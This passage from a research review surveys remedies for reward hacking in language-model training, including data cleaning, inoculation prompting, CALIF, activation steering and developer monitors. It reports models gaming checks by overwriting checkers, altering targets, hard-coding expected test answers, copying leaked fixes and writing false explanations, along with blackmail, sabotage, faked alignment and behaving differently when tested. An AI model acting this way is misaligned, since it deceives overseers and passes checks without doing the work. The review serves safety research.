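By contrast, when Khalifa and colleagues penalised detected hacks in a 7-billion-parameter model on the same task, hacking fell below 20 percent and the model kept its honest performance. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose monitors with blind spots that would make penalties fail, and did not measure how often this happens in practice. They also acknowledge that their alternative, training a removable part of the network on the flagged answers, often leaves a model worse at its task than a penalty does.

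## Changing the data, the instructions or the model's internals

A monitor can penalise a hack only after the model has tried it. Developers can act earlier by removing hacks from the examples a model learns from or by changing the instructions it trains under. After training, they can adjust the model's internal activations while it works. These methods differ widely in how much they reduce task performance. In one experiment, two remedies both cut hacking below 20 percent, but the model solved most of its problems with one and none with the other.

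### How a few bad examples spread

That experiment used the Countdown-Code arithmetic task. In one problem, models had to reach 57 using 6, 83, 96 and 10 exactly once. One model failed to find an answer and rewrote the checking function so that it always returned True. Another changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Both answers earned a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

Most off-the-shelf models didn't learn such tricks from reinforcement learning alone. But developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. This common way of cleaning data removes honest failures but keeps successful hacks. Because o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a problem, about 1.2 percent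 of the remaining examples (fewer than 200) were hacks.

Right after fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then increased the hacking, most of all in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which ended up hacking 96.3 percent of the time when it always chose its most likely next token and 85.0 percent when it sampled at random from its predictions. Its true reward fell as hacking increased, so it had unlearned how to do the arithmetic honestly. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same examples but never learned to hack.

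The examples also influenced which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overwrote the checker, whereas a smaller model that had learned to hack without any examples always moved the target. The hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a language-model judge classed as cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent. In these cases the model wrote the tests' expected answers into its code, a different hack from the one it had practised.

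Removing only some of the hacks from training data may not be enough. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each and varied the share that were hacks. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19 percent when the share was 5 percent, compared with roughly 45 to 52 percent when it was 10 or 20 percent. But Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80 percent at every share, and a lower share only delayed the increase.

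### The same hacking rate, very different performance

Khalifa and colleagues then tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a lenient prompt warning, they asked the model not to modify the test file, and in a strict one, they added that any trick would invalidate its solution. They also tried penalties for detected hacks and inoculation prompting, which means requesting the hack during training and dropping the request afterwards. Finally, they removed every hack from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning.

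All of these brought hacking below 20 percent, but the true reward varied greatly:

| Remedy | True reward | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Strict warning | Fell to zero | A description of the hack |
| Lenient warning | Settled near 0.40 | A description of the hack |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered | A description of the hack |
| Penalty | Recovered and kept improving | A hack detector, run on every new answer |
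| Cleaned data | About 0.78, the highest | A check of the true answer, run once on a fixed set |

The warnings suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did. Anyone who looked only at the hacking rate would have preferred the strict warning, even though it produced a model that solved nothing.

Cleaning the data worked best. It kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the loophole stayed open and the proxy reward didn't change. The model apparently tried the hack too rarely for training to reinforce it, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues.

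The success of the penalties is more surprising, because a detected hack still received a reward of $1 - p$, where $p$ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, while an honest failure received nothing. As in the LeetCode calculation, honest attempts therefore had a higher average reward than detected hacks only if the model succeeded often enough, which meant more than 25 percent of the time under the largest penalty and more than 75 percent under the smallest. That would explain why larger penalties suppressed hacking better, and why penalties suit tasks that the model can learn to do well.

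The remedies also differ in how much checking they require. To clean the data, designers need to know which solutions are correct, but they can check a fixed set once, before training. If they used the same check as the reward, they would have to run it on every answer the model writes. That is easy for arithmetic but could be too expensive when checking requires an expert.

At least in Countdown-Code, a penalty doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Every hack involves editing something the model should have left alone, so a program can detect it by comparing the files before and after. Many real hacks can't be detected this way. Khalifa and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where designers can verify it, and using penalties otherwise. They also advise making the checker read-only, though a model could still change the target unless the target is protected too.

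Cleaning had little downside here because only about one example in 80 was a hack. The downside is greater when good and bad behaviour occur in the same examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) notes that filtering then discards useful training material and may leave only a small clean set. It instead proposes training on the clean examples with ordinary prompts, to show the model the desired behaviour, and on the mixed examples with inoculation prompts.

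### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting is meant for data that designers can't clean. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). If the training solutions contain hacks, the designers add an instruction to the training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case." After training, they return to the ordinary prompt.

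The idea is that fine-tuning changes a model only as much as it must to reproduce the examples. If an example shows a hack after an ordinary request, the model has to become more inclined to hack in general. If the prompt asks for the hack, the model can reproduce it by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on its default behavior. The model can still learn other things from the examples, such as correct syntax.

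In the most extreme test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a model without instruction training, on programming problems whose solutions were all hacks that returned the value the visible test expected. With inoculation, the model hacked less and solved more problems than after ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it also solved more problems than before training. When half of the training solutions were correct, all four prompts led to an improvement over the starting model.

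Wichers and colleagues found similar benefits in three other settings, where the training data taught a model to rely on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, agree with users' mistakes or write toxic replies. Inoculation didn't significantly harm task performance when they applied it to clean data, which matters because designers often don't know whether their data contain hacks. But in one of these settings, the model became worse at following instructions in general.

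The choice of prompt makes a large difference. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, no prompt drew out any hacking, so the rule couldn't help choose between prompts. Small changes in wording also mattered. When a model was trained on arithmetic with a user who was always right, telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its later tendency to agree with wrong answers. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit.

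*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports worse results on that arithmetic task. When the task was rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. Suppression isn't enough for this kind of behaviour, because the model has to both reject the claim and give the right answer.

Inoculation can suppress useful skills too. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke examined seven setups and found that training with one fixed prompt can tie everything the model learns to that prompt. Without that prompt, the model hacks less often, but it may also show less of the skill the designers wanted. Varying the prompt's wording brought back more of both the skill and the unwanted behaviour. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing the model with a different prompt from the one used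 in training. This can't fully explain the programming result, because Wichers and colleagues also tried unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, and these worked much less well.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Wichers and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, so asking for the hack changes what it trains on. In the Countdown-Code runs, the inoculated model hacked almost 100 percent of the time during training and almost never after the request was removed. But a model that passes every check by hacking gets little training in arithmetic, and GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer earns the same reward. This is probably why the inoculated model's true reward fell early and only partly recovered.

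Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, report a worse result with Qwen3-4B. They used the LeetCode loophole from *Steering RL Training*, which lets a model define its own tests, and compared inoculation with two penalties for drifting from the starting model. The first was the usual KL penalty, which applies under the training prompt. The second, their own persona-preserving regularisation, trains the model under a "Programmer" system prompt but penalises changes in how it answers with no system prompt.

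They tested each model under four system prompts, including one that forbade hacking. The table averages the results:

| Training | Hacking rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 39.5% |
| No protection | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Usual KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 0.05% | 44.2% |

The unprotected model solved 44 percent of problems and hacked another 50 percent, so it hacked nearly everything it couldn't solve. The persona-preserving penalty removed these hacks without reducing the number of problems solved. Inoculation left most of the hacking in place, and the model ended up no better at programming than before training.

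The hacking results are much clearer than the performance results. Problem-solving scores varied by up to 6 points between runs, which is more than the average gain from training. The comparison also lacks a model trained in an environment without loopholes, so it can't show how much more the protected model might have learned.

It is unclear why inoculation eliminated hacking in one experiment and not in the other. Zhao and colleagues put the request in the system prompt, while Khalifa and colleagues added it to the user's message and described the exact loophole. Wichers and colleagues noticed in early tests that putting the request in the system prompt harmed a model's abilities more. The models and tasks also differed, so placement is only one possible reason.

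Zhao and colleagues suggest that their penalty works by making the model less likely to try the hack. The penalty must still let the model improve without hacking. The model's score with no system prompt rose from 43.3 to 45.1 percent even though the penalty applied in that case, but a gain this small is well within the variation between runs.

### Preventing hacks and preventing their wider effects

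Some researchers also use inoculation to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to hack its training tasks may start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their findings: models that learned to hack programming tasks went on to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims.

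Of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, inoculation most reliably kept reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment. They used a system prompt during training that presented hacking as acceptable, and the resulting models still hacked but didn't become broadly misaligned. One interpretation is that a model that hacks against its instructions learns that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, and that giving it permission to hack prevents this.

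Jose and Stastny reproduced the result independently. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass only by hacking. They then measured misbehaviour in simulated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

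Models that learned to hack did so in nearly all their answers by the end of training. In the simulated situations, those trained without inoculation misbehaved much more than models that had never learned to hack, while those trained with it misbehaved about as little as those models. Since correct code couldn't pass the tests, the experiment didn't measure whether inoculation preserves programming ability.

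A low misalignment score is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped hacking. These inoculated models failed completely by the definitions used for task performance, because they collected the proxy reward without doing the work. But if developers can't find every loophole, inoculation still has a substantial benefit because it limits the damage to the tasks with loopholes.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), however, found no measurable gain from inoculation. The models rarely misbehaved in most of the tests, and the margins of error were wide, so Golechha and colleagues agree that the result is weak evidence either way.

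Inoculation may also hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling it a "malicious, evil assistant". The model then misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Wording was a poorer predictor, so designers can't find the risky prompts just by looking for ones that resemble the inoculation prompt. This evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

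Jose and Stastny also tried to replace the prompt with a lasting belief. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models without the documents, so a model's stated views on hacking are a poor guide to what it will learn from doing it. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt.

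### Rewarding what the checker leaves out

All these methods keep the flawed proxy reward. Designers can instead correct it if they can work out what it omits. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) does this for requests with a rule that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required number of figures.

The program checks only the rule, so a model can pass without answering. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to give an explanation containing exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Language-model judges rated this 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the rule. Another rule was not to repeat any word more than five times, which led a model trained on the program's verdicts to answer a question about some Python code with the single word "config".

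To find what the reward omits, Yoon and colleagues apply Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a rule $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The first term on the right depends on whether the answer obeys the rule, which the program checks. The second depends on how likely the answer would be without the rule. The last is the same for every answer. The usual reward leaves out the second term, so it doesn't penalize "config" for being a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation.

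Adding a bonus for likelihood to correct this also led to reward hacking. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Its answers grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10.

The researchers' method, CALIF, therefore rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model answers each request once with the rule and once without it. The average log-likelihoods of these answers, both measured as replies to the request alone, set the lower limit $\ell_0$ and the upper limit $\ell_1$. A new answer with log-likelihood $\ell$ and a positive score $r$ from the program then earns

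$$r' = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \leq \ell \leq \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is normally 0.1. For example, if the limits are −1.5 and −0.8, an answer that obeys the rule gets a reward of 1 at a log-likelihood of −5, 1.1 at −1.2, and 0 at −0.5, where it is suspiciously predictable.

GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, so a bonus of 0.1 can matter even next to a reward of 1. If every answer obeys the rule, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and the division gives a small bonus as much effect as a large one. That may be why every bonus the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1, preserved the quality of the answers.

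They trained three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, two of them both with and without written reasoning. The averages over the five configurations were:

| Training | Rules satisfied | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Program's verdict only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept about 43 percent of the gain in rule-following and all of the quality. It is debatable whether the remaining 57 percent is a real loss. Obeying the rule is part of what the user wants, so it is more than a proxy, but many of the extra passes came from nearly empty answers. When ordinary training turned a failed rule into a satisfied one, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points, compared with 0.28 under CALIF.

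Results on three other benchmarks suggest the tradeoff was worthwhile. These benchmarks score answers against detailed lists of requirements, many of which no simple program can check. CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the program's check alone did so in 14.

A stronger KL penalty couldn't match this. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality raised the share of satisfied rules only from 22.22 to 23.00 percent, while CALIF reached 28.78 percent with the same quality. CALIF assumes that the starting model already answers well when there is no rule, since that model's answers define the range. A much better answer phrased in an unexpected way would get no bonus.

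### Steering a model while it works

Designers can also intervene while the trained model is in use, without changing its training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B working as a coding agent that could edit files and run commands for up to 120 turns.

A layer's activations at each token form a vector, and the researchers looked for a direction that distinguishes hacking from honest work. In one method, they averaged the activations in passages where the model decided to hack and in passages where it declined, then derived a direction by comparing the two averages. In another, they trained a vector that makes sentences such as "I should not reward hack" more likely and the model's own hacking sentences less likely.

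They then used these directions in two ways. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount. Capping changes an activation only if it goes too far towards hacking. If $v$ is the direction, with length 1, and $\tau$ is the limit, capping replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h - \max(0,\ v \cdot h - \tau)\, v$$

With a limit of −8, an activation that measures −3 along the direction moves down by 5, to −8, and one that measures −10 doesn't change.

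The evaluation used 30 programming tasks, each in two versions. One version had incorrect tests, so the agent could pass only by hacking. The other had the original tests and measured ordinary ability. The agent attempted each version of each task twice, so each figure is based on 60 attempts.

| Method | Hacking rate | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 75% |
| Instructions against hacking | 2% | 77% |
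| Capping at −8, averaged direction | 3% | 77% |
| Addition, trained vector, strength 12 | 0% | 77% |
| Addition, trained vector, strength 16 | 0% | 82% |
| Addition, trained vector, strength 20 | 0% | 72% |

The drop in hacking is too large to be chance, but the apparent rise in ability from 75 to 82 percent could be. The 90 percent confidence intervals overlap (65 to 83 and 72 to 88), and the neighbouring steering strengths gave 77 and 72 percent. The results are consistent with steering not reducing ability, but 60 attempts could easily miss a loss of several points. Some other settings did worse, and with one of them the model solved only 63 percent.

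Written instructions did almost as well as steering, which suggests that the strict warning failed in Countdown-Code because of training under a warning, not because warnings are ineffective in general. But instructions are easy to override. Most of the benefit disappeared when Meek and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message saying that the only goal was to pass the tests. They didn't report adding that sentence for the steered agent, so it is plausible but untested that steering is harder to override.

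Steering had worse side effects outside programming. The researchers tried it on 309 written tasks, such as producing text for a grader with an obvious weakness, and retrained the vector with sentences better suited to these tasks. At strength 24, hacking fell from 42 to 12 percent, while the share of garbled or otherwise unusable answers rose from 4 to 6 percent. At strength 28, hacking fell to 6 percent but unusable answers rose to 11 percent. The stronger setting raised the share of honest, complete answers only from 82 to 83 percent, because unusable answers rose almost as much as hacking fell.

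## What developers of large models report

A company that trains a large model to repair software or do office work usually can't compute the true reward exactly. It relies instead on benchmark scores, which a model may also be able to hack, and on counts of hacks, which include only those its monitors catch. In several reports from 2026, hacking fell while performance rose. This is good evidence that large-scale training can reduce hacking and improve performance together, but much weaker evidence that safeguards don't lower performance.

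### Why a lower score can mean a better model

Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks. A model solves 50 of them and passes the tests on another 15 by hacking, so it scores 65. After the developer blocks the hacks, the model solves 5 of those 15 tasks and fails the other 10. Its score falls by 10 points to 55, although it now solves 55 tasks instead of 50.

The model may not have learned anything in between. Perhaps it could already solve those 5 tasks and hacked them because that was easier. In that case, its ability is unchanged, even though its true success is higher and its score is lower.

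### A monitor for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, reports a very similar case. The team trains coding agents on real repairs from the software site GitHub. It restores a project to its state before the repair, describes the problem to the agent and rewards any change that passes the project's tests. The tests check only the final code, so an agent that looks up the published repair gets the same reward as one that works it out.

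The team had already deleted later changes from each project's history and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then used an automated review to see what the model Qwen-Turbo did during its attempts, and how often each behaviour coincided with passing the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
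| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up a repair elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last two were associated with an above-average pass rate. The Qwen Team interprets this as a sign that cleaning up the environments removed much of the benefit of the older tricks. That may be right, but the figures are only weak associations. An agent might start tampering with the tests only after failing to solve the task honestly. Tampering could then improve its chances on a hard task even though attempts that involve tampering pass less often than average.

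The team's monitor reads the whole record of an attempt, including commands, network requests and the files the agent opened. It checks the record against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub, and penalises the agent when it finds one. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer examines recent attempts, mainly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any new shortcut that keeps recurring to the list. This makes it harder for the model to drift towards hacks that the monitor misses.

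The paper reports results on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. A "clean" pass is one that didn't trigger the monitor. The ordinary score counts both clean and hacked passes.

| Benchmark | Ordinary score, no monitor | Ordinary score, monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
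| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 61.1% | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The ordinary score fell on all three benchmarks, by about 8 points on average, while clean passes rose by about 20 points. Hacked passes dropped from 28.6 to 0.6 percent. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising during training while clean performance fell sharply near the end. Researchers have seen the same pattern in much smaller models.

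The 20-point gain probably overstates how much more the monitored model learned. On SWE-bench Verified, the unmonitored model triggered the monitor in 51 percent of its attempts and passed about 75 percent of the rest. Those may have been easier tasks, but the model could probably also have solved many of the tasks it hacked. Part of the gain would then come from a model using an ability it already had.

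The same monitor determines what counts as clean, so any hacks it missed would appear in the table as honest successes. The regular updates make this less likely, but the reviewer that proposes them can also miss hacks.

The Qwen Team also had some success improving the reward itself. When a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code to get higher scores. Training with a judge that clicked through the finished page in a browser led to higher test scores, and code length stayed stable.

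### Taking the answers out of the environment

Xiaomi's LLM-Core team put more of its effort into prevention. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of two models, Pro, with about 1 trillion parameters, and Flash, with about 310 billion. The team trained both on software repairs, among other tasks, and in early experiments saw what it calls solution leakage, in which the agent finds a published repair and copies it.

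The agents had several ways of doing this. One had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, so it installed a newer release and read the corrected code. Another cloned the latest version of the plotting library Matplotlib. A third, working on the web framework Django, read through the history of the original bug report to find the fix. Each of these could produce a perfectly good patch, which is why tests alone can't catch them. (Human programmers do this all the time, and nobody minds. It counts as hacking here because the task was meant to teach the model to work out repairs.)

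Xiaomi combined four safeguards:

- **Alignment data.** Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on corrected versions of its own hacks. In each, it reflects on the faulty reasoning, revises that step and carries on with the task as specified.
- **Environment repair.** The team removed build logs, leftover patches, cached files and later project history, and isolated the agents from the network.
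- **Screening.** A separate "hack agent" searched the cleaned environments for remaining exploits. It found many that had never come up in training. The team repaired the environments and ran it again, until it could no longer find a working exploit in any of them.
- **Auditing.** During training, reviewers kept checking the agents' attempts for new tricks. For most coding tasks, an AI grader also set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before the algorithm compared the attempts in a group.

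Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training, while the score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 for Pro and from 48.7 to 65.7 for Flash.

The 2 percent figure comes from a run with the safeguards, and no comparable run without them is reported, so it is unclear how much hacking the safeguards prevented or whether the models would have learned faster or slower without them. The figure is also not negligible in absolute terms, since each training step used about 25,000 attempts, and 2 percent of those is 500.

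The closest thing to a controlled test is Xiaomi's comparison of Flash trained on programming tasks with and without the AI grader, which also gives more credit to better-written solutions. Without the grader, attempts quickly grew longer and gains in the pass rate became hard to sustain. The model also developed habits such as hiding errors and adding settings that suited only the evaluation. With the grader, the pass rate was still rising at step 52 and patches were smaller. This suggests that closer scrutiny can help performance, although zeroing out hacks is only one of several things the grader does.

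### One model, many hacking rates

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, a long report on its abilities and risks. Several cards include tests on impossible tasks, which have no honest solution, so any apparent success must be a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate on impossible programming problems as 37.5 percent, against 45.0 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to hack, the rates were 20.0 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0 to 31.6 percent.

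These figures measure how readily a model hacks when it has no other way to succeed, so they don't show how often it fakes ordinary work. They are also easy to get wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected the impossible-task numbers in its May system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) measures hacking during training. The two are the same model with different restrictions on use. An AI judge looked for episodes in which the model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and checked whether the attempt earned reward. In a large group of coding environments, rewarded cheating made up between 0.12 and 0.44 percent of episodes for earlier models, from Opus 4.6 through Fable 5, and about 0.06 percent for Mythos 5.1.

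Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20 to 28 percent of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is bad often depends on the context. Still, the gap suggests that rewarded cheating was so rare in large part because cheating seldom succeeds in these environments. That helps performance, because training then reinforces mostly honest work, but it makes the low rate less informative about how the model would behave in environments with weaker defences.

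Some computer-use training environments showed a login screen without supplying a password, and rewarded the model for guessing one. In a later test with new environments, Mythos 5.1 and every other production Claude model tried to guess credentials every time. On a wider set of unfamiliar computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15 percent of the time. Its hacking rate therefore ranged from 0.06 percent to 100 percent, depending on where Anthropic measured it.

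Anthropic tested new environments for loopholes, but the older models it used weren't capable enough to find some of them, and it didn't recheck old environments after improving its methods. A full audit later found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or had loopholes that allowed it.

### Hacking and capability side by side

Six weeks before that card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a review of about 1.5 million training episodes. It listed kinds of misbehaviour, including editing or deleting tests in order to pass, but gave no rate for any of them. An outside benchmark that offers agents tempting shortcuts is more useful for the two newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that on this benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent.

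Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a capability benchmark that counts how often an agent's work on a paid freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and Opus 5.5 about 21 percent.

| Model | Hacking | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Kinds listed, no rate | Substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 |
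| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.06% of coding episodes rewarded for cheating, lower than earlier models | Better than Mythos 5 on most tests |
| Opus 5.5 | About 30% on the outside benchmark | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | About 10% on the outside benchmark | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index |

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Newer models thus tend to look better on both counts, but only the last two rows use the same tests. Between July and September, Anthropic dropped SWE-bench Verified from the coding benchmarks in its card, switched to a new version of a professional-work test, and expanded its behavioural audit from about 1,600 scenarios to 2,100. Anthropic also warns that each model was trained on a different mix of environments, so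 differences in the training figures may reflect the environments.

The ranking can also depend on the measure. Opus 5 had the best overall result of any Claude model on that audit, but it was significantly more likely than Mythos 5.1 to use answers leaked in its coding environment without telling the user.

What counts as a hack is sometimes debatable. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic on a benchmark that marked the model down for helping a customer in a way the designers hadn't anticipated. Anthropic called this creative problem solving but acknowledged that it could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

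The bigger difficulty is that a new model differs from the last one in its data, training environments, graders and often its size. Unlike the controlled experiments with penalties and screening, a comparison of two releases therefore can't isolate how any safeguard affected performance. The newer model might have scored higher or lower without it.

The number of hacked tasks can fall even without any safeguard. The model that solved 50 of 100 tasks honestly and hacked 15 was hacking 30 percent of the tasks it couldn't solve. If its successor solves 80 tasks and hacks 30 percent of the remaining 20, it hacks only 6. The successor solves more tasks and hacks fewer, but it is just as likely to hack a task it can't solve. Impossible tasks avoid this problem, which is a good reason to keep reporting results on them.

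Some drawbacks of avoiding reward hacking wouldn't show up in any comparison of finished models. Anthropic withdrew the faulty half of its computer-use environments from future training until it could improve them. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentary, it also paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what the training data was teaching its models. Both decisions mean giving up some training for a time, and nobody outside the company can tell how much capability was lost as a result.

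### Models that recognise the test

A low hacking rate may also mean that the model detected that it was being tested. peralice added a line to one environment of the outside benchmark, identifying it as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covered only this environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is hard to attribute to chance.

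Anthropic's own tests are consistent with this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of the models' internal activity during the behavioural audit. A judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43 percent of its transcripts. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

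Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments, so peralice at first thought that Anthropic might have solved straightforward reward hacking. Some of the cheating that the graders flagged looked like false alarms, because the model's explanations of its solutions were innocent. But those explanations were false, since the numbers in them differed slightly from the ones in the model's code. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed grader but wasn't designed as a trap.

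## How to judge a claim that safety cost nothing

Unlike comparisons of commercial releases, controlled experiments can isolate a safeguard's effect on performance. Several have found no hacking and no loss of performance. The strength of this evidence depends on what the researchers compared, what they knew about the true reward, and how many times they repeated the training.

### The policies to compare

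An unprotected agent that hacks is easy to beat. In the insulin simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference policy did far better than the hacking policy without any further training. Beating the hacking policy therefore shows only that the safeguard prevented some damage. Researchers also need to compare the agent with the starting policy, to see whether it learned anything, and with the oracle, to see how much it could have learned.

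Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, describe a case where leaving out the oracle would hide most of the loss. They trained a small language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which features of the request had determined the decision, so they had a true reward for every explanation. Reinforcement learning on the true reward raised the model's average true reward from 0.731 to 0.871.

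In another run, the model was trained on a proxy that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. The model did this almost every time from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught it nothing. Its true reward ended at 0.714, which was 0.157 below the oracle. The proxy looks harmless only if that result is compared with the starting score, which was about the same.

Another useful test is to apply the safeguard in an environment without a loophole. Any drop in performance there must come from the safeguard being too restrictive, whereas in an environment with a loophole it could also come from hacks the safeguard missed. Wu and Tang ran this test with their reward discount, and Opryshko and colleagues ran it with the harmless version of Box Moving. Neither found a meaningful loss.

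Evaluations should also compare a complicated safeguard with a simple one, as Opryshko and colleagues did when they tested the update gate against a frozen reward model.

All the methods need equally careful tuning. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) warns that popular algorithms are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that common experimental practice produces weak statistical evidence. If researchers try twenty settings for their own safeguard and one for the oracle, the safeguard may match the oracle only because it was tuned more.

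### When a safeguard beats its oracle

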